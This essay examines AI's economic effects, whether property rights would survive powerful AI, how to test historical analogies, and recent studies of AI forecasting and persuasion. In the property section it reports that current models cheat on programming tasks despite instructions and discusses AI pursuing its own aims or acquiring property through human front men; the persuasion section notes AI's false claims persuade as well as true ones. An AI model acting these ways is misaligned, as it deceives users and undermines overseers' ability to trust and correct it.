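Everyone might still live comfortably despite this kind of inequality. If AI cut the price of most goods to a hundredth of today's, £10,000 in savings would buy as much of them as £1 million does now. Land in central London would be an exception, since AI cannot make more of it, and so would anything people want because others can't have it. Someone with no savings would need a gift or a government payment, but even a small one could buy a lot.

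Alexander takes this view in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, which mocks well-paid technology workers for fearing that they will join a "permanent underclass". He argues that even if a few people ended up owning almost everything, their donations would make everyone else rich. Amodei, for example, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth.

How soon charity could do this depends on growth. Laine calculated that if American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to people abroad, their wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift could provide everyone on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. Even if their wealth grew 30 percent a year, this would take about 42 years. People who lost their jobs early could not wait that long and would depend on tax-funded support.

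Taxing owners would be easier in some ways than it is now. Trammell and Patel point out that governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work. In another essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander thinks voters would quite likely approve much heavier taxes if the alternative were immortal, unemployed billionaires ruling them forever.

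Capital is hard to tax because it can move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its taxes, the investor puts all new money into the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after roughly a decade if returns were 5 percent a year, but within a year if they were 100 percent. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, because they would not need a skilled local workforce. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a tax with broad international agreement could stop inequality from growing, and that fast growth would make agreement harder, because a tax haven could soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

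Britain's taxes on inherited wealth show that a democracy can break up large fortunes. But Britain did this when the state needed millions of workers and soldiers, who had recently gained the vote. If the state acted partly because it needed their cooperation, governments would be wise to spread ownership of AI companies before labour loses its value.

### Who would enforce the claims

All of this assumes that owning something still means controlling it. *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the idea that shares in AI companies will entitle people to moons and galaxies. The essay argues that property rights rest on force, and that an AI far more powerful than any government would have no reason to respect them. The Aztecs, for example, had plenty of gold but could not stop the Spanish from taking it.

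Alexander, replying to the essay, agrees that nobody would get anything from an AI that pursued its own aims against people's wishes. But he thinks AI may well keep following its developers' written instructions, which would probably tell it to serve its users and obey national law. Property would then survive mainly because nobody had the time or power to replace it. His critics answer that current models still cheat on programming tasks despite their instructions, and that a company could secretly change the instructions to favour itself.

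*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a possible outcome between these two. AI systems might accumulate property alongside people, either by acquiring legal rights or by acting through human front men. As long as the AI systems respected human ownership of physical capital, people could keep an economy of their own, perhaps with fairly limited inequality.

Owners can also lose control while keeping their legal title. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do and seldom overrule them. If AI systems ran the company, made decisions faster than people could follow and dealt mostly with other AI systems, shareholders might keep receiving dividends but be unable to change anything the company did.

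English landowners kept their estates partly because the industrialists who overtook them relied on the same property law and courts to protect their factories. Many industrialists also bought country houses of their own. AI systems, or a few people who commanded them, would have a similar reason to respect other people's property only if they also depended on the courts, and an owner with an obedient automated army would not need courts for protection.

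## How to test a historical analogy, and how past ones have fared

Writers have drawn lessons about AI from factory motors, horses and landowners, and several of these lessons contradict one another. A few checks can separate the stronger comparisons from the weaker ones. How much to trust historical analogies in general depends on how earlier forecasts turned out.

### What makes an analogy strong

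In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they resemble the Earth in many ways. They circle the sun, get their light from it, and in some cases have moons. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann gave mice a new compound and saw their tails curl into an S, an effect that researchers had seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound would also relieve pain as morphine does, and it did.

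Reid had the longer list of similarities but the weaker argument. The philosopher Paul Bartha discusses both cases and gives two conditions for a good analogical argument, which he develops in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). The shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the old case, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it. Having a moon has no obvious connection with having inhabitants, but morphine's effects on tails and on pain plausibly both came from how it acts on the nerves.

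An argument that meets both conditions makes its conclusion plausible, which for Bartha means worth taking seriously. It does not provide a probability or a date. For technologies, his conditions suggest a procedure:

1. State the conclusion precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.
2. Name the mechanism that produced the past outcome.
3. Check whether each part of that mechanism is present now.
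4. Look for differences that would break it.
5. Compare other technologies, including some that disappointed.

The fourth step covers only relevant differences. For example, the difference in weight between software and a dynamo matters only if weight helped cause the delay.

People often skip the fifth step because they tend to forget failures, which can leave them studying only successes such as steam, electricity and computers. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, said that people would one day have electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear plants now supply about 9 percent of the world's electricity, and utilities still charge customers for how much they use. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, but airlines retired it in 2003 without a replacement.

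### A library index and a language model

A technology can have different effects in different settings, so it helps to say where the mechanism operates. The telegraph shortened the time between an event and the news of it, but in commodity markets it also made modern speculation possible. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, take this example from the historian James Carey and complain that people who call AI the new printing press seldom say whether they mean cheap copies, the weakening of old authorities or the speed of cultural change.

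Their remedy is to describe each technology by the human activity it enters (the "site"), the principle it uses to organise that activity (the "logic") and the technical process that carries out the principle (the "mechanism"). They apply this to a library index and a language model.

| | Library index | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Finding information | Finding information |
| Logic | Point to where the knowledge is | Infer a probable answer |
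| Mechanism | Entries that link a term to a page or shelf | Prediction of the next fragment of text from patterns in the training data |
| What the user receives | A source to read | A finished answer |

One way to test a historical analogy is to separate structural effects, which follow unavoidably from how the technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on people's choices. Printing inevitably made it possible to produce thousands of identical copies of a text, but the split in the Catholic Church also depended on translators and on princes willing to protect the reformers.

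Qadri and colleagues count the loss of provenance, the record of where a claim came from, as a structural effect of language models. A model blends its sources before it writes, so a claim from a scientific journal and one from a chat forum can come out in the same confident prose. Many systems now search for documents and then write an answer based on them. Qadri and colleagues think this only partly solves the problem, because the user still reads the model's rewording. For important uses, they suggest limiting models to searching and summarising a fixed database that people can audit.

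They admit that the line between structural and contingent is open to dispute. Nobody can easily trace how a model arrived at an answer, but that may be partly because companies have chosen not to publish their training data. The loss of provenance may likewise owe more to product design than they acknowledge, since a system that quotes a passage word for word and links to it gives the reader much of what an index gives.

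The distinction between structural and contingent effects is still useful for testing analogies. A structural effect should recur wherever its mechanism does, while a contingent one also requires institutions similar to those in the original case. Someone who argues that AI will break up today's universities because printing broke up the Church has to identify who would support the breakup, as the princes supported the Reformation.

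### "Electricity took decades, so AI will"

This claim is too vague to test, because more than a billion people already use AI. A testable version is that AI will add less than one percentage point to annual growth in American output per hour until at least 2045.

The slow rebuilding of factories around electric motors had several causes, and only some of them apply to AI.

| Cause of delay | Does it apply to AI? |
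|---|---|
| Owners kept old buildings and engines until they wore out | Partly, for old software; hardly at all for office procedures |
| Most factories could not buy power from outside | No. Most users already had a computer or phone and an internet connection |
| Managers had to redesign the work | Yes |
| Licences, liability and professional rules | Yes, and probably more than for factory motors |

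The difference in the last row strengthens the conclusion. But the analogy could fail if AI agents do the redesigning themselves, an ability they have so far shown mainly with software.

Personal computers make a long delay look less certain, because they reached the average country about 14 years after their invention, much sooner than electricity did. But nuclear power never brought the promised abundance, so a list of technologies that succeeded slowly cannot show that AI will eventually succeed.

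The comparison with electricity therefore supports some delay wherever people have to redesign their work, but it does not support the date of 2045.

### "Horses were replaced, so people will be"

A testable version of the claim that AI will displace workers as engines displaced horses is that most adults will be unable to earn a living wage by, say, 2050. Horses lost their work because engines did nearly all of it more cheaply and no new work appeared that needed animal muscle. Neither condition holds for people yet.

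The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made a similar forecast about radiology in 2016. He predicted that computers would read scans better than radiologists within five years, and said that hospitals should stop training new radiologists. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, has since increased its number of radiologists by 55 percent.

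Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes Hinton's explanation of his mistake. He said that faster and cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. In terms of the procedure, Hinton overlooked the growth in demand and mistook one task for the whole job.

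He may still turn out to be right. He now calls the forecast "way early" and says that AI is starting to take over the reading of scans. Townhall concludes that AI will mainly raise productivity, but ten years of evidence from one profession cannot establish that. Demand for scans could stop growing while the machines continue to improve.

Workers fare better in a wider set of cases. The economist James Bessen looked at about 270 occupations in the 1950 American census and found that automation had since eliminated only one, the lift operator. But many others shrank a great deal, and none of the machines involved could do most human work.

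The differences between people and horses, mainly that people can own machines and vote, could protect people's incomes but not their wages. So the comparison is a fair warning about what would happen to wages if AI did everything more cheaply, but it is not evidence that AI will reach that point.

### Choosing the wrong precedent

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers had to decide whether to fight in Vietnam. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong reconstructs their reasoning from declassified documents and interviews. He finds that the comparison with the Korean War influenced them most. American troops had saved South Korea from a communist invasion in 1950, but China entered the war when they advanced into the North. Khong argues that this memory explains why Johnson sent troops and why he increased the bombing of North Vietnam only gradually.

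George Ball, a senior official at the State Department, had already written a memorandum listing the differences between Korea and Vietnam. In Korea the United States had a mandate from the United Nations, an ally with a stable government, and an enemy that had sent a large army across a border. South Vietnam had unstable governments and was fighting an insurgency. Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide. He did not persuade his colleagues, partly because they did not see the United States as a colonial power like France.

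Khong tested whether officials had picked their comparisons afterwards to sell a decision they had already made, and found evidence that they had not. They used the same comparisons in private, and the Korean precedent fitted the particular option they chose. He concluded that policymakers tend to pick precedents for surface resemblance and then discount evidence that does not fit. Ball had carried out the fourth step of the procedure correctly, but it made no difference because the other officials had already settled on the Korean comparison.

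Khong's evidence comes from one famous disaster, so it shows how analogies can mislead but not how often they do. Historians may have paid less attention to leaders who used a precedent well, because there was less to explain.

Adam Tooze describes another error, choosing analogies with comforting endings. The story of the Manhattan Project is easier to tell because nuclear war has not followed, and the story of factory electrification ends in the boom of the 1920s. Pessimists have their own favourites, such as the horses and the Aztecs, so the more general mistake is to choose a case for its ending, happy or not. One safeguard is to write down the mechanism first and then ask whether the case would still seem relevant if it had ended differently.

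### What became of Paul David's expectation

In 1990 Paul David suggested that the productivity gains from computers might simply be late, as the gains from dynamos had been. American output per hour had grown by about 1.5 percent a year since 1973. Between 1995 and 2004 it grew by about 3 percent a year, then slowed to roughly its earlier rate.

Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, says studying electrification helped economists understand and predict the delay. But he wants them to give equal weight to the computer boom, which raised growth for only a decade, and to the long boom after the Second World War, which was not driven by any radical new technology.

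David deserves credit for expecting an improvement when many economists did not. But his prediction was easy to meet, because he gave no date or size, and an upturn in 2005 would have fitted almost as well. Some of the extra growth also came from the companies that made computers and chips, and that growth had much less to do with other firms learning to use computers. His mechanism explained why gains would be late, but not how long they would last, because that depended on what people invented next.

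### How often technology jumps

One way to judge whether AI could advance suddenly is to count how often other technologies have. The research group AI Impacts tried to do this in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Its researchers collected suggestions of sudden advances, found historical data for each, worked out the earlier rate of progress and calculated how many years ahead of that trend each new record was.

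Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new invention has now taken it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the invention arrived 95 years early.

The researchers examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years. They then looked for jumps of at least a century that clearly departed from a well-established trend. Only ten events qualified, including these four:

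| Event | Measure | Approximate size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 350 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | 7,000 years |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained a jump of this kind. People had suggested most of the cases because they looked sudden, so that share is roughly an upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate, quicker check of 50 technologies, which found big jumps in 12. Its author guessed that about four of those would hold up under closer study, and thought even that might be too many.

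Technologies that made a large jump on one measure often improved much less on another. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for texts longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but lost money for years before its owners sold it.

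Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden change. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't matter for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. AI agents could have a similar threshold. An agent that makes a serious mistake every day needs a supervisor. It may not need one if its mistakes fall to one a year, so slow gains in reliability could change employment quite suddenly.

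The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Chess programs never made as much as ten years of progress in a single jump between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the current neural network boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend. This is some evidence against sudden leaps in AI, but gradual progress can still be fast. Printing caused no clear jump in the number of books, but it began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104. Grace also found that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump.

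### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress by several groups, including his own. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers should have taken their "six months" to mean six to 18 months.

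| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
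| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| First solution by AI of a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median AI researcher in 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were more optimistic than most and still far too low. He gives one reason that applies to any forecast based on past trends. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would continue at the new pace or return to the old one. He often assumed a pace between the two, but the new pace continued.

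These misses are correlated. If AI improves faster than people expect, they will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at once. Eighteen months is also a short period, and forecasters who doubled their estimates today could easily overshoot if progress slowed.

Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on national output or employment by now. The recent record therefore counts heavily against forecasts that AI's abilities will improve slowly, but much less against forecasts that the economy will change slowly.

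### Whether AI can out-forecast people

Kapoor and Narayanan made two testable predictions. They said AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They reasoned that human limitations matter less in most real tasks than in chess.

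The main test of forecasting is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the earlier trend and projected that AI would draw level in November 2026. AI drew level sooner than that. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system came from a company called Cassi AI.

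AI has only matched superforecasters on the benchmark, not outperformed them, and the human side of the comparison was weak. Superforecasters had last answered the benchmark's questions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and had little chance to update their answers, although research has found that teams beat individuals. It also objects that many questions are about things like sports results and temperature records. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its description of the test matters because Kapoor and Narayanan specifically mentioned teams and geopolitics.

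Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters can see the market's price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had reliably beaten that price by August. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their scores on these questions may be similar partly because both stayed close to the market price.

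In September 2026, an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, calls such tournament successes "more like exhibition results" than the results of strict contests.

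Professional forecasters have done better in contests designed to compare them with AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's professionals led the bots in each of four quarterly contests up to mid-2025, though one lead could have been due to chance. They were still ahead of individual bots on a more recent Metaculus leaderboard.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still think AI is worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Governments would find such forecasts especially useful because they concern the effects of a decision.

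The prediction has therefore narrowly survived so far. To refute it, AI would have to beat current teams of trained forecasters by a clear margin on geopolitical questions. Both sides would need to agree in advance on which tools the teams could use, because an AI could hardly ever beat people who were free to copy the best AI's answers. For many customers, AI only needs to match the teams. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

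### Whether AI can out-persuade people

The prediction about persuasion looks more doubtful. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

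The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points. No individual persuader did better than the AI average.

AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. Normally it replied almost instantly, with nearly 300 words to their 54, and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 under these limits. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This undercuts the reasoning behind the prediction, because persuasion by text seems to be more like chess than Kapoor and Narayanan thought, in that a machine can win by speed.

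The fourth experiment came closer to testing whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interest, rather than just change their opinions. It gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by nearly 7 pence, and AI raised it by 21 pence. The donors ended up with less money, but people who give to a children's charity usually want to help, so talking someone into a worthless investment would be a much better test.

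The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers detectably affected a new decision made about four and a half months later.

| What the predictions specify | Forecasting | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Yes, but with answers from 2024 in the main test | Yes |
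| Teams with simple tools | No | No; the debaters had coaching beforehand but wrote alone |
| The task named | Only partly, since few questions are geopolitical | Hardly, since the only sacrifice was up to £1 for charity |
| AI clearly ahead | Not in the main test | Yes |

Hackenburg and colleagues have refuted the broader idea that trained people can match AI at persuasion by text. They have not tested whether AI is better than people at getting others to harm themselves, or whether it would be more persuasive face to face or against someone the listener already trusts. AI could still help a fraudster, because in their study its false claims persuaded people about as well as its true ones, and participants could seldom tell them apart.
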